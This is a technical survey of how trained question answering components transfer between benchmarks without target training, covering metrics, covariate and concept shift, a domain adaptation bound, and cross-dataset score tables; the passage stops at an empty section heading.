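# Zero-shot transfer of trained question answering components between benchmarks, and when it fails

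## Question answering components and what zero-shot transfer means

A question answering system takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer, usually a few words long, from a collection of text such as Wikipedia. In most systems, one part finds documents that may hold the answer, another may rank them, and another picks out the answer. A component is a part with its own trained parameters. Developers train a component on a benchmark, a published set of questions with known answers or known relevant documents, and then often run it on questions of another kind.

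Zero-shot transfer means training a component on one benchmark, the source, and testing it on another, the target, with no training on the target's examples. The setting is common because labelled questions take time and money to produce. *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021), a collection for testing retrieval systems, lists 19 datasets, of which only 8 have training data. Anyone who wants a trained retriever for the other 11 has to use one trained on other data.

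### One question through the pipeline

A multi-hop question is one whose answer needs facts from two or more documents. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) includes a question about the earlier band of the Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the album *Apple* came out. Finding the answer, Malfunkshun, requires two Wikipedia paragraphs. The article on Mother Love Bone identifies the member as its frontman, Andrew Wood, and the article on the album *Return to Olympus* names Wood as the singer of Malfunkshun.

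The question goes first to a retriever, which returns a ranked list of documents from the corpus, the collection it searches. BM25, an older method still in wide use, ranks documents by the words they share with the question, gives rare words more weight, and needs no training. A dense retriever is trained to turn the question and every document into vectors (lists of numbers), and it ranks documents by how close their vectors are to the question's. The complete question answering system in *R2-D2* (Fajcik, Docekal and colleagues, 2021) uses a dense retriever called DPR, which stores a vector of 768 numbers for each of 21,015,320 Wikipedia passages and passes on the 200 that best match the question. DPR's training moves the vectors of a question and a passage that answers it closer together, and pushes the question's vector away from those of passages that don't.

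A passage that the retriever misses is hard to recover later. *Revisiting the Open-Domain Question Answering Pipeline* (2020) treats the retriever's recall as an upper bound on the performance of later components, and this limit still matters. In *Retrieval is Cheap, Show Me the Code*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) sorted 100 wrong answers from their own system by cause, and missing evidence accounted for about half.

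A reranker then reorders the list. It takes the question and one passage as a single input and scores how likely the passage is to contain the answer. Comparing the two texts word by word requires far more computation than comparing two stored vectors, so the reranker processes only the shortlist. For each question, Fajcik and colleagues trained theirs on one passage that contains the answer and 23 that the retriever had ranked highly but that do not contain it. With the reranker, they cut the input of one of their readers from 128 passages to 24.

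The reader takes the question and the surviving passages and returns the answer. An extractive reader marks a span, a run of consecutive words in a passage, by scoring possible start and end points. In the example it should mark "Malfunkshun". A generative reader writes the answer out and can use words that appear in none of the passages, so the retriever's recall limits it less strictly. Extractive readers learn from questions, passages and the position of the answer. Some benchmarks give only the answer string. For these, Fajcik and colleagues counted every matching string in the retrieved passages as correct, so some training targets may be in sentences unrelated to the question.

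The parts of R2-D2 were trained separately, so a researcher can swap in a reader or reranker from another benchmark, leave the rest of the system alone, and see how the results change.

### Search agents, routers and verifiers

The pipeline above searches once. For the Mother Love Bone question, that search may retrieve the band's article but miss *Return to Olympus*, because neither Wood nor the album appears in the question. A search agent can search repeatedly. It is a language model that takes the question and everything it has written and retrieved so far, and outputs either another query or a final answer. In this example, a good run would search for the band, find Wood's name in the results, and then search for Wood.

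*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained such an agent by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the rewarded behavior more likely. The model writes a query between two markers, a program runs the search and appends the results to the text, and the model continues until it answers or reaches its action limit. The reward depends only on the final answer, for instance on whether it exactly matches the reference string. Nobody labels good queries, and the training update excludes the retrieved text.

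A router chooses how the system handles a question, for instance with no search, one search, or a search agent. Its input is the question, sometimes with scores from a first retrieval, and its training labels usually record which route answered each question correctly. R2-D2 ends with a similar component, a classifier that takes the scores of the best extracted span and the generated answer and picks one of the two answers. Fajcik and colleagues trained it only on questions where exactly one of the two was right.

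A verifier takes the question, the evidence and usually a proposed answer, and scores whether the evidence supports that answer, or whether it is enough to answer the question at all. It has to be trained on both good and bad cases. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) is one source, with a set of about 50,000 questions that pairs each answerable question with a similar unanswerable one.

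### The benchmarks that recur

- *SQuAD*, by Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), has 107,785 questions that crowdworkers wrote about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, with each answer a span of the paragraph.
- *NewsQA*, by Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016), has 119,633 questions on 12,744 CNN articles, from writers who saw only the headline and summary points.
- *TriviaQA*, by Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), takes about 95,000 questions from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites and adds evidence documents gathered afterwards.
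- *Natural Questions*, by Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019), pairs real Google queries with Wikipedia pages, on which annotators marked the answer or recorded that there was none.
- HotpotQA has 112,779 questions, most of them multi-hop, that crowdworkers wrote from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs.
- 2WikiMultiHopQA has 192,606 multi-hop questions, which Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, generated from templates and the facts in Wikidata, a public database.
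- MuSiQue has about 25,000 answerable questions of two to four hops, joined from single-hop questions and filtered to make skipping a step difficult ("What currency is used where Billy Giles died?").
- PopQA has single-fact questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure.
- Bamboogle has 125 hand-written two-hop questions that Google's search engine answered wrongly when its makers tried them.
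- MS MARCO is a retrieval benchmark with 532,761 training pairs and 8.8 million passages, and many retrievers and rerankers learn from it.

### The scores

Exact match (EM) is the percentage of answers that equal a reference answer after a script removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit. It combines precision, the share of the system's words that appear in the reference, and recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the system's answer, as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If a question has several reference answers, the best match counts. If the reference is "1996" and the system returns "in 1996", EM is 0, precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. Trischler and colleagues use this pair to show how EM gives no credit to answers that are equally good, though they report its F1 as 0.5.

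Retrieval has its own metrics, including recall@k, the share of a question's relevant documents that appear in the first k results. If a question's two relevant documents are the Mother Love Bone article and *Return to Olympus*, and a retriever ranks them first and fourth, recall@3 is 0.5 and recall@10 is 1. Recall ignores order within the first k, whereas nDCG@10 is higher when relevant documents are ranked higher. Each relevant document at rank i in the first 10 adds 1 / log2(i + 1) to a total, which is divided by the total for a perfect ordering. In this example, nDCG@10 is (1 + 0.43) / (1 + 0.63), or 0.88. With graded relevance, the numerator for each document can be more or less than 1. Thakur and colleagues chose nDCG@10 for BEIR because it handles both yes-or-no and graded relevance.

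Researchers usually evaluate verifiers and other detectors by AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. If a detector of unanswerable questions has an AUROC of 0.8, it scores a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one 80% of the time. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't show whether a particular cut-off for refusing to answer is sensible.

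### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

Researchers use "zero-shot" for two kinds of experiment. Here, as in Thakur and colleagues' work, it means training a component on a source benchmark and running it unchanged on a target benchmark. It can also mean giving a general language model an instruction and a question, with no worked examples in the prompt and no training for the task. Jin and colleagues seem to use this second sense when they contrast "zero-shot" with learned retrieval.

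Sun and colleagues tested a question answering system before and after training it on another benchmark, though they do not call either test zero-shot. In their system, a language model writes a short program that calls a search function and an answering function. With a prompted 7-billion-parameter model and no training for the task, it scored 33.4 EM on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 11.8 on MuSiQue. After reinforcement learning on HotpotQA, it scored 49.4 and 20.7. Neither version was trained on the two test benchmarks, but only the scores after training on HotpotQA measure transfer, because the prompted version has no source benchmark.

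Prompting a large language model is still a useful alternative to transferring a trained component. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, compared models over more than 14,000 shifts between domains, such as from one topic to another. Models trained for a specific task did best on their own domain, but large language models given a few worked examples in the prompt often did better on a new one. The prompted models also lost some accuracy when the examples came from a different domain than the test questions.

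Papers also differ in how they use "transfer". *MULTIQA* (Talmor and Berant, 2019) uses it only when the model gets some extra training on the target, and uses "generalization" when it gets none.

### Three ways to state a loss

A transferred component almost always scores differently on the target benchmark than on the source, and there are three common ways to express the difference. The source-to-target drop is the component's source score minus its target score. The transfer gap is the target-trained reference minus the component's target score, where the reference is the score the same kind of component gets on the target after training on it. The relative transfer loss is the transfer gap divided by that reference.

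For example, Talmor and Berant tested transfer between SQuAD and NewsQA with a reader built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They trained one copy of the reader on each benchmark, using 75,000 examples each time, and tested both copies on both benchmarks. All scores are exact match (EM).

| Trained on | Tested on | Score on source | Score on target | Target-trained reference | Drop | Transfer gap | Relative loss |
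|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | NewsQA | 78.0 | 31.8 | 46.0 | 46.2 | 14.2 | 31% |
| NewsQA | SQuAD | 46.0 | 60.4 | 78.0 | −14.4 | 17.6 | 23% |

The SQuAD reader scores 46.2 points lower on NewsQA than on SQuAD. A reader trained on NewsQA scores 46.0 there, 14.2 points more than the SQuAD reader, so only 14.2 points of the drop come from training on the wrong benchmark. The other 32.0 points are the difference between the same kind of reader's scores on the two benchmarks when it is trained on each benchmark's own data. Calderon and colleagues give the general rule that the drop (their "source drop") equals the transfer gap (their "target drop") plus this in-domain difference.

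Most of the drop, then, reflects how much harder NewsQA is for a reader of this kind. NewsQA is also harder for people. When Trischler and colleagues had the same four English speakers answer 1,000 questions from each benchmark, the speakers scored 65.0 EM on SQuAD and 46.5 on NewsQA. This 18.5-point drop is much smaller than the reader's 32.0, so NewsQA has difficulties that affect BERT more than people. Some of the human drop also comes from disagreement about where an answer begins and ends, which EM counts as error.

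The second row shows the opposite problem, where the drop alone hides a loss. The NewsQA reader scores 14.4 points higher on SQuAD than on its own benchmark, but 17.6 points lower than a reader trained on SQuAD. Which direction has the larger loss also depends on the measure. The loss is larger in points when moving to SQuAD, but larger as a share of the attainable score when moving to NewsQA.

Measuring the transfer gap requires training the reference on labelled examples from the target, and the result depends on how many there are. For targets with no training data, a researcher can report only the drop or the bare score.

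## What changes from one benchmark to another

The transfer gap shows how much performance a component loses when it is trained on a different benchmark from the one it is tested on, but not why. The cause is distribution shift, meaning any difference between a component's training data and its test data. SQuAD and NewsQA, the pair in the last example, differ in source text, document length, and how much of the text the question writers saw. The SQuAD reader's 14.2-point gap combines the effects of these differences.

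### Covariate shift and concept shift

Let x be a component's input and y the correct output. For a reader, x is the question with its passages and y is the answer. For a retriever or reranker, x is a question and a document, and y is whether the document is relevant. A benchmark is a sample from a joint distribution p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y|x), where p(x) is how often each input occurs and p(y|x) determines which output counts as correct for a given input.

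Covariate shift is a change in p(x) while p(y|x) stays the same. Concept shift is a change in p(y|x). These terms vary between fields and papers. *Cross-Lingual Adaptation using Structural Correspondence Learning* (2010) uses "dataset shift" for any change in the joint distribution and treats covariate shift as a special case. *To Adapt or to Annotate* (Dua, Strubell and colleagues, 2022) uses "label shift" for a change in p(y|x), although the term usually means a change in p(y), the overall frequency of each output.

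Under pure covariate shift, a component loses points because the target has more of the inputs it handles badly. A component that gave the right output for every possible input would lose nothing. Under concept shift, even a component with a perfect source score loses points, and the new rule cannot be inferred from the target's questions and documents alone.

### Shifts in the input

The most visible change is the source text. Dua and colleagues trained their system on Wikipedia and tested it on medical abstracts, Stack Overflow and Reddit posts, news and Japanese statutes. Some failures came from words whose usual meaning differs between corpora. In a question about what "plants" at Narora, Kakrapar and Tarapur produce, the word means power plants, but in medical abstracts it usually means living ones. Other failures came from passage length. Spider, a dense retriever, did best on the source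 benchmark but returned too many short passages when the corpus mixed short and long ones. Pooling all the target corpora into one index cut its accuracy by about 15%, and excluding passages under 50 words restored it.

Question wording depends on the people or programs that write the questions. HotpotQA and WikiHop both require multi-hop reasoning over Wikipedia, but WikiHop's questions are pairs of an entity and a relation from a database, not sentences. Talmor and Berant attribute the poor transfer between the two to this difference.

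Wording is also fairly easy to measure. In *On Correlating Factors for Domain Adaptation Performance*, Yüksel and Kamps (2025) sorted questions into types by their first word ("what", "how", yes/no and so on) and compared the mix across datasets. They also measured how much the 10,000 most frequent words of two datasets overlap. They adapted retrievers to new domains with machine-generated questions. With one adaptation method, the gain was larger when the generated questions were more varied in type, had a mix closer to the test questions, and shared more vocabulary with the test documents. With a second method, only overlap with the test domain predicted the gain. These correlations are with the benefit of adaptation, so they are only indirect evidence about why performance drops without it.

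SQuAD, HotpotQA and DROP all use Wikipedia text, but their questions require different kinds of reasoning. SQuAD questions mostly require matching their wording to text near the answer. HotpotQA questions are mostly multi-hop, and DROP questions need arithmetic or counting. Talmor and Berant compared ten datasets by the language of the documents, the language of the questions and the kind of reasoning, and found that scores fell as the datasets differed in more of these ways.

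Benchmarks also differ in how common the entities they ask about are, and this can reverse the ranking of retrievers. In *RPDR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that NV-Embed, a dense retriever built on a large language model, put the answer in its top ten passages for 89.9% of PopQA questions about common entities but 55.0% of those about rare ones. BM25 did so for 53.8% of the questions about common entities and 62.6% of those about rare ones.

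Inside a pipeline, a component's input also depends on the component before it, so a new retriever gives the reader different passages for the same questions. Some components are more sensitive to this than others. When Dua and colleagues had BM25 search the pooled index instead of each dataset's own corpus, their reader's F1 fell by at most about 3%.

### Unanswerable questions

A benchmark that includes unanswerable questions can shift in either way. The share of such questions is part of p(x). *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of work on when models should decline to answer, lists benchmarks where this share ranges from 20% to over 50%. It can also differ between splits of one benchmark. *Know What You Don't Know* (2018), which introduced SQuAD 2.0, reports that 43,498 of 130,319 training questions are unanswerable (33%), compared with 5,945 of 11,873 development questions (50%). A reader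 that has learned the training proportion starts with too low a prior probability that a development question is unanswerable.

Filtering a benchmark's questions can also change the share that are unanswerable. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026) describes training language models on SQuAD 2.0 questions that a weak teacher model always got wrong and a stronger one sometimes got right. After this filter, unanswerable questions made up 26.5% of the training set for one model and 49.9% for another. Both models were evaluated on the same development set, in which half the questions were unanswerable.

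The definition of "unanswerable" can also change, which is concept shift. In SQuAD 2.0, crowdworkers wrote questions that resemble answerable ones but cannot be answered from the paragraph. MuSiQue makes questions unanswerable by removing a supporting paragraph. Other benchmarks collect questions that nobody can answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports that detectors had average AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.98 on the kind of question they were trained on, but some fell close to chance on another kind.

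### Shifts in what counts as correct

Annotators on different projects mark answers differently. One NewsQA example asks where the boxer Vernon Forrest was killed, and the reference answer is "in southwest Atlanta, Georgia". A reader whose source benchmark leaves out prepositions would return "southwest Atlanta, Georgia", which scores 0 on EM and 0.86 on F1. F1 can also give no credit to a correct answer. *Quasar* (2017) reports that the scoring script marked human testers wrong for entering "0" where the reference was "zero".

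Annotation rules can also change the number of answers. *How Many Answers Should I Give?* (2023) describes a case where the single answer "scheduled bus service" becomes two spans, "scheduled" and "bus service". It also reports average answer lengths of 1.6 words in one dataset and 3.1 in another. EM falls quickly as answers get longer, and F1 falls much less. *FQuAD* (2020) shows this for a French dataset modelled on SQuAD, where scores on the French and English datasets were the same in F1 but six points apart in EM. When EM drops between a benchmark with short answers and one with longer answers, part of the drop is therefore due to EM being stricter on longer answers.

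For retrievers and rerankers, the equivalent problem is that benchmarks define relevance differently. *LUCid* (2026) points out that training on MS MARCO teaches a retriever to treat similarity as relevance, because the relevant passages are usually close in meaning to the question. In ArguAna, one of the BEIR datasets, the query is an argument and the relevant document is its counter-argument. In an example from *xPRT* (2026), the query argues that legalizing drugs would reduce crime. The widely used retriever E5 ranks first another argument from the same debate, which is a reasonable match by topic but doesn't mention crime. The correct document is instead the counter-argument that people on drugs commit most drug crimes.

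*Inferential Question Answering* (Mozafari, Zamani and colleagues, 2026) changed the definition more drastically. No passage in its dataset, QUIT, states the answer. A passage for "Which Spanish-speaking footballer holds the most titles?" might say that the player comes from Argentina, played for FC Barcelona and won the World Cup, and the system has to infer that the answer is Lionel Messi. Each passage strings together up to five clues, and it counts as fully relevant if at least one of three small language models can get the answer from it. The dense retriever BGE placed a relevant passage in its top ten 82% of the time on Wikipedia and 22% of the time on QUIT. BM25 went from 72% to 0.25%, because QUIT's questions and passages share almost no words. Part of the fall may instead be covariate shift, since QUIT's passages are strings of hints rather than ordinary Wikipedia prose.

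A loose definition of relevance can also hide a failure. Dua and colleagues counted a retrieval as successful if the answer string appeared anywhere in the top 100 passages. On questions from Stack Overflow, BM25 succeeded about 83% of the time, but the reader's F1 was about 11%. They then sampled 50 wrong answers per dataset from cases where retrieval had counted as successful. In about 65% of these cases, the passage contained the answer string but didn't answer the question. For example, a passage about a tunnel connecting the Oval Office to the East Wing counted as answering a question about the name of the president's office.

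### Estimating which kind of shift is present

Researchers rarely know p(x) or p(y|x), so Dua and colleagues tested for shifts by running the source-trained components on 100 labelled examples from each target. The retriever scored the correct passage for each question against a sample of others. If the scores were close to uniform, they concluded that the inputs had shifted. They also measured how strongly the reader favoured the correct answer over a sample of other answers. If it did so less strongly than on source questions, they concluded that p(y|x) had shifted.

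By this test, the Stack Overflow questions had only covariate shift. A biomedical set and a Reddit set had only concept shift, NewsQA and a set of clinical cases had both, and SearchQA, which uses quiz questions over Wikipedia, had neither. These categories partly predicted how much it helped to add machine-generated training examples, made without any target labels. The examples improved F1 by about 8.5 points on average where one factor had shifted and 3.5 where both had.

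The test is only a rough guide because it measures whether the source components are useful on the target, which depends on the components as well as the data. Dua and colleagues call identifying the type of shift quite challenging. Scores can also be low when the test finds "no shift", as on SearchQA, where the source-trained reader's F1 was 34.6.

### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical reader answers 80% of "who" and "when" questions correctly and 50% of "why" questions. Its source benchmark has mostly "who" and "when" questions, and its target has mostly "why" questions.

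| Test set | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Source: 90% who/when, 10% why | 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 | 77% |
| Target: 40% who/when, 60% why | 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 50 | 62% |
| Same target, with a span convention that rejects a tenth of the correct answers | 0.9 × 62 | 55.8% |

The reader's score drops 21.2 points from the source benchmark to the target. Covariate shift accounts for 15 of those points, which the reader would lose even if it were as accurate on each kind of question as before. Concept shift accounts for the other 6.2.

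The size of the transfer gap depends on what training on the target would fix. If a target-trained reader learned the span convention but was no better at "why" questions, the reference score would be 62% and the transfer gap 6.2 points, a relative loss of 10%. If training also raised its accuracy on "why" questions to 70%, the reference score would be 74% and the gap 18.2 points, even though the transferred reader's score is the same in both cases.

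### The domain adaptation bound

The standard theoretical result on transfer without target labels comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For any model h from a class of models H, it limits the error on the target, ε_T(h):

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The version for finite samples adds a term that shrinks as the samples grow.

The first term, ε_S(h), is the model's error on the source. For a reader, this is the share of source questions it gets wrong.

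The second is half the divergence between the two input distributions. Any two models in the class disagree at some rate on the source and at some rate on the target, and the divergence is twice the largest difference between those rates across all pairs. If two readers disagreed on 5% of SQuAD questions and 60% of NewsQA questions, half the divergence would be at least 0.55. Measuring disagreement requires only inputs, not answers. Ben-David and colleagues show that one can estimate a divergence of this kind by training a classifier to tell source examples from target examples. If the classifier does no better than chance, the estimate is near zero, and if it separates them perfectly, the estimate is 2, the maximum.

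The third term, λ, is the combined source and target error of the best joint hypothesis, the single model in the class for which that sum is lowest. It is small only if one reader could do well on both benchmarks. Conflicting span conventions increase λ, because a reader that always drops prepositions, or always keeps them, makes errors on one of the benchmarks. A flexible enough reader could recognize CNN text and switch conventions, which would reduce λ, but the divergence between the benchmarks is large for a class of models that can tell them apart.

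Work on covariate shift assumes that source and target share a labelling rule. Ben-David and colleagues allow the rules to differ but expect the difference to be small in practice. That is plausible for their example, a spam filter moving to a new user, but less so for question answering, where benchmarks often differ in their rules for answers and relevance.

The bound is of little use as a forecast here. Measured by exact match, the SQuAD reader's error was 0.22 on SQuAD, and the NewsQA reader's was 0.54 on NewsQA. If those are about the best this kind of reader can do, λ is at least 0.76. Adding the SQuAD reader's source error of 0.22 puts the bound on its NewsQA error at 0.98 before any divergence, but its actual error there was 0.68. The divergence would probably be large too, since Wikipedia and CNN text are easy to tell apart. An upper limit also can't predict a gain, like the NewsQA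 reader's higher score on SQuAD.

The theorem covers yes-or-no classification. The same argument works for exact match with one reference answer per question, but it fails when there are several, because it assumes that two correct answers must be the same. The bound still helps identify why transfer fails, because it separates a change in inputs, which unlabelled data can reveal, from a conflict between tasks, which takes labels to detect.

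### Changing only the text

Most pairs of benchmarks differ in so many ways that the effect of any one difference is hard to isolate. The cleanest attempt is *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020), which repeated SQuAD's collection procedure on four bodies of text: new Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. The team kept the original instructions and interface, adjusted the original pay for inflation, and matched SQuAD's passage lengths. They then ran over 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard, unchanged, on the new questions. For a human baseline, team members answered about 1,000 questions per set after 500 practice questions with feedback.

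| New test set | Questions | Mean F1 drop, models | Mean EM drop, models | F1 drop, humans | Slope of linear fit (F1) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7,938 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 2.7 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 10,065 | 3.8 | 5.75 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 9,803 | 14.0 | 20.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon | 9,885 | 17.4 | 24.8 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

Miller and colleagues split the change in a model's score into three parts. Let S be the original test set, drawn from distribution D, and S′ the new one, drawn from D′. With L for the model's average loss,

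L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

The difference between a model's scores on the original and new test sets has three parts. The first is the adaptivity gap. Researchers had tried models on the same SQuAD test set for years and kept what scored well, so those scores might have been higher than the models would get on new questions from the same source. The second is the distribution gap, the effect of moving from the original distribution D to the new distribution D′. The third is the generalization gap, the chance variation from which questions were sampled for the new test set.

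The new Wikipedia set measures the adaptivity gap, because its text comes from the same source as SQuAD's. The newest and best models did not lose the most on it, as would be expected if years of reuse had inflated the scores, and scores on the two sets lay along a straight line. The generalization gap is also small, since the confidence intervals on the new Wikipedia set averaged ±0.6 F1. The distribution gap therefore accounts for nearly all of the 14.0-point drop on Reddit and the 17.4-point drop on Amazon.

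People's scores fell about as much on new Wikipedia articles (2.7 points) as on Reddit and Amazon text, so the small drops on Reddit and Amazon probably have little to do with where the text came from. The models have trouble with Reddit and Amazon text that people don't.

The linear fit between SQuAD and Amazon scores has a slope of 1.36. A model one point better on SQuAD tended to be 1.36 points better on Amazon, so stronger models tended to lose less. BiDAF, a pre-BERT reader, lost 21.0 points on Amazon, while a large BERT model lost 11.9.

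A single model can drop far more than the average. XLNet, a language model from 2019, ranked first on both SQuAD, with 95.1 F1, and the new Wikipedia set. On the New York Times set, where the average model lost 3.8 points, it scored 84.4 and fell to rank 34. Its EM fell by about 40 points, which suggests that many of its answers overlapped the reference but had the wrong boundaries. Correcting for unusual characters didn't remove the drop. A close variant, XLNet-123, scored 94.9 on SQuAD and 92.8 on the Times set, where it ranked third, so XLNet's fall was not predictable from its SQuAD score or its model family.

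Miller and colleagues also tested explanations like the one in the worked example. They reweighted each model's SQuAD F1 on each type of answer, such as people, dates or places, by how often that type occurs in the new set. On Reddit, this predicted a drop of 2 to 3 points, but the actual drop was 14.0. Reweighting by the difference in sentence structure between question and passage predicted a drop of 1.9 points, and reweighting by the reasoning required predicted almost none. The models scored lower within each category, which a change in the mix of categories can't explain.

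Even this design doesn't completely isolate the effect of the text, because people ask different questions about different texts. In hand-labelled samples, matching a question's wording to the passage's required world knowledge for 8.3% of SQuAD questions and 20.3% of Reddit questions. According to the reweighting test, though, that difference doesn't explain the drop.

More varied training data helped some models. Delphi, which was trained on six question answering datasets including SQuAD, lost 6.7 F1 points on Reddit and 6.9 on Amazon, and had the best result on both sets. Many other models with the same extra data did no better than the SQuAD-only models.

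Two years later, *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) extended the experiment to over 350 models and 15 target datasets, including Miller and colleagues' four. Most models again followed a common trend, regardless of size or architecture. The exceptions were language models that answered from a prompt, with or without a few worked examples. They did better on the other datasets than fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score. The best fine-tuned model beat the best model using worked examples by more than ten points on SQuAD, but the two were about level on the other datasets. Fine-tuning GPT models on SQuAD reduced their advantage on the other datasets, moving them closer to the common trend as the number of training examples increased from 16 to 1,024.

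## Transfer of readers

What a reader carries over from its source benchmark depends partly on whether it extracts its answers or generates them.

### How readers produce an answer

An extractive reader built on BERT takes the question and a passage as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector h_i for each token. Fine-tuning, which continues a language model's training on a particular task, adds two vectors of weights, w_s for starts and w_e for ends. The start score of token i is the dot product of w_s and h_i, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

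p(start = i) = exp(w_s · h_i) / Σ_k exp(w_s · h_k)

The end probabilities use w_e in the same way. *Single-dataset Experts for Multi-dataset Question Answering* (Friedman, Dodge and Chen, 2021) states the usual assumption that the probability of the span from token i to token j is p(start = i) × p(end = j). Training raises the probabilities of the reference answer's start and end.

A reader learns the annotation habits of its training data. For example, one NewsQA reference answer is "in southwest Atlanta, Georgia". If a reader gives a start probability of 0.3 to "in" and 0.6 to "southwest", and an end probability of 0.9 to "Georgia", the span with the preposition scores 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and the span without it scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so the reader returns the shorter one. Training on a source that leaves out prepositions produces this preference, and nothing in a NewsQA question corrects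 it.

BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so Talmor and Berant cut long documents into chunks, ran the reader on each, and kept the span with the highest raw score. They trained on each chunk separately, which does not train the scores to be comparable across chunks. DocQA, an older reader they also tested, normalises its probabilities across all the chunks.

An extractive reader can only return a span of the passage, and 33,573 of DROP's roughly 96,000 questions can be answered that way. Talmor and Berant trained on those questions but tested on every development question, so even the reader trained on DROP reached just 17.9 EM.

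A generative reader produces one token at a time, choosing each from its whole vocabulary. The probability of an answer a is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the question q, the passages c and the answer so far:

p(a | q, c) = Π_t p(a_t | a_1, …, a_(t−1), q, c)

The training loss usually counts only the answer tokens. Developers today often use LoRA, which freezes the language model's weights and trains a small addition to them. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + (α/r)BA, where B and A are narrow matrices of rank r. *Evidence Interfaces Shape How Retrieval-Augmented Readers Use Support* (2026) gives typical settings: r = 8 and α = 16 on the attention matrices of a 14-billion-parameter model, one pass over the training set, and answers of at most 32 tokens. Training on a source benchmark in this way can teach a reader how long an answer should be as well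 as where to find it.

### Ten datasets against each other

The most complete cross-dataset table for readers comes from Talmor and Berant (2019), who trained a separate BERT reader on 75,000 examples from each large dataset and tested each one on the datasets it had not seen. SearchQA pairs questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with snippets from Google results. TriviaQA appears twice, once with web snippets and once with Wikipedia pages. The last five rows are smaller datasets used only as targets: CQ (real Google queries), CWQ (multi-hop questions over web snippets), ComQA (questions from a community question site), WikiHop and DROP. All scores are exact match, and the loss is the relative transfer loss from the best listed source.

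| Target | SQuAD | NewsQA | SearchQA | TriviaQA, web | TriviaQA, Wikipedia | HotpotQA | Target-trained reference | Loss, best source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | – | 60.4 | 23.3 | 36.3 | 35.5 | 54.5 | 78.0 | 23% |
| NewsQA | 31.8 | – | 12.7 | 18.8 | 19.4 | 25.6 | 46.0 | 31% |
| SearchQA | 8.4 | 10.1 | – | 39.2 | 27.8 | 19.6 | 52.2 | 25% |
| TriviaQA, web | 37.8 | 37.6 | 53.2 | – | – | 37.3 | 60.7 | 12% |
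| TriviaQA, Wikipedia | 33.4 | 28.4 | 35.4 | – | – | 34.9 | 50.1 | 29% |
| HotpotQA | 11.8 | 8.0 | 5.2 | 8.8 | 8.7 | – | 24.2 | 51% |
| CQ | 23.6 | 24.1 | 30.3 | 35.4 | 30.3 | 27.7 | 30.8 | −15% |
| CWQ | 12.0 | 12.4 | 18.5 | 19.7 | 16.5 | 15.5 | 27.1 | 27% |
| ComQA | 20.0 | 18.9 | 25.8 | 28.6 | 23.6 | 22.1 | 51.6 | 45% |
| WikiHop | 4.6 | 7.1 | 12.4 | 6.3 | 12.6 | 10.2 | 52.9 | 76% |
| DROP | 5.5 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 9.1 | 17.9 | 49% |

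Talmor and Berant report that the best source fell short of the target-trained reference by 31.5% on average, close to the 32% average loss in the table, but the losses vary widely. SearchQA and the web version of TriviaQA, which both pair trivia questions with web snippets, transfer best. A reader trained on SearchQA loses 12% on TriviaQA, and one trained on TriviaQA loses 25% on SearchQA.

Transfer was worst on WikiHop, which has database-style questions. The HotpotQA reader scored 10.2 there against a reference score of 52.9, and two readers trained on trivia did slightly better. Fine-tuning on at most 15,000 WikiHop questions raised the score from 12.6 to 50.5, so the reader could evidently do the task once it had seen the question format.

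BERT's pretraining text also affected the results. BERT readers did much better than DocQA on Wikipedia and news. When trained on NewsQA and tested on SQuAD, for example, BERT scored 60.4 and DocQA 41.9. The gain was small on web snippets, where BERT scored 53.2 and DocQA 50.3 when trained on SearchQA and tested on the web version of TriviaQA. BERT was pretrained on Wikipedia, and much of the apparent transfer between benchmarks may come from this shared pretraining.

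TriviaQA allows a cleaner test of the effect of the documents alone, because the same questions come with Google snippets, Bing snippets or Wikipedia pages. Readers transferred between search engines with little loss. On Bing snippets, the Google-trained reader scored 53.6 and the Bing-trained reader 53.1. On Google snippets, the Bing-trained reader scored 3.5 points below the Google-trained one (57.2 against 60.7). The losses were larger between Wikipedia and Google. The Wikipedia-trained reader scored 12.3 points below the Google-trained one on Google snippets (48.4 against 60.7), and the Google-trained reader scored 6.8 points below the Wikipedia-trained one on Wikipedia pages (43.3 against 50.1). Talmor and Berant found these gaps with the questions held fixed, whereas Miller and colleagues had new questions written for each body of text.

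### The affinity measure

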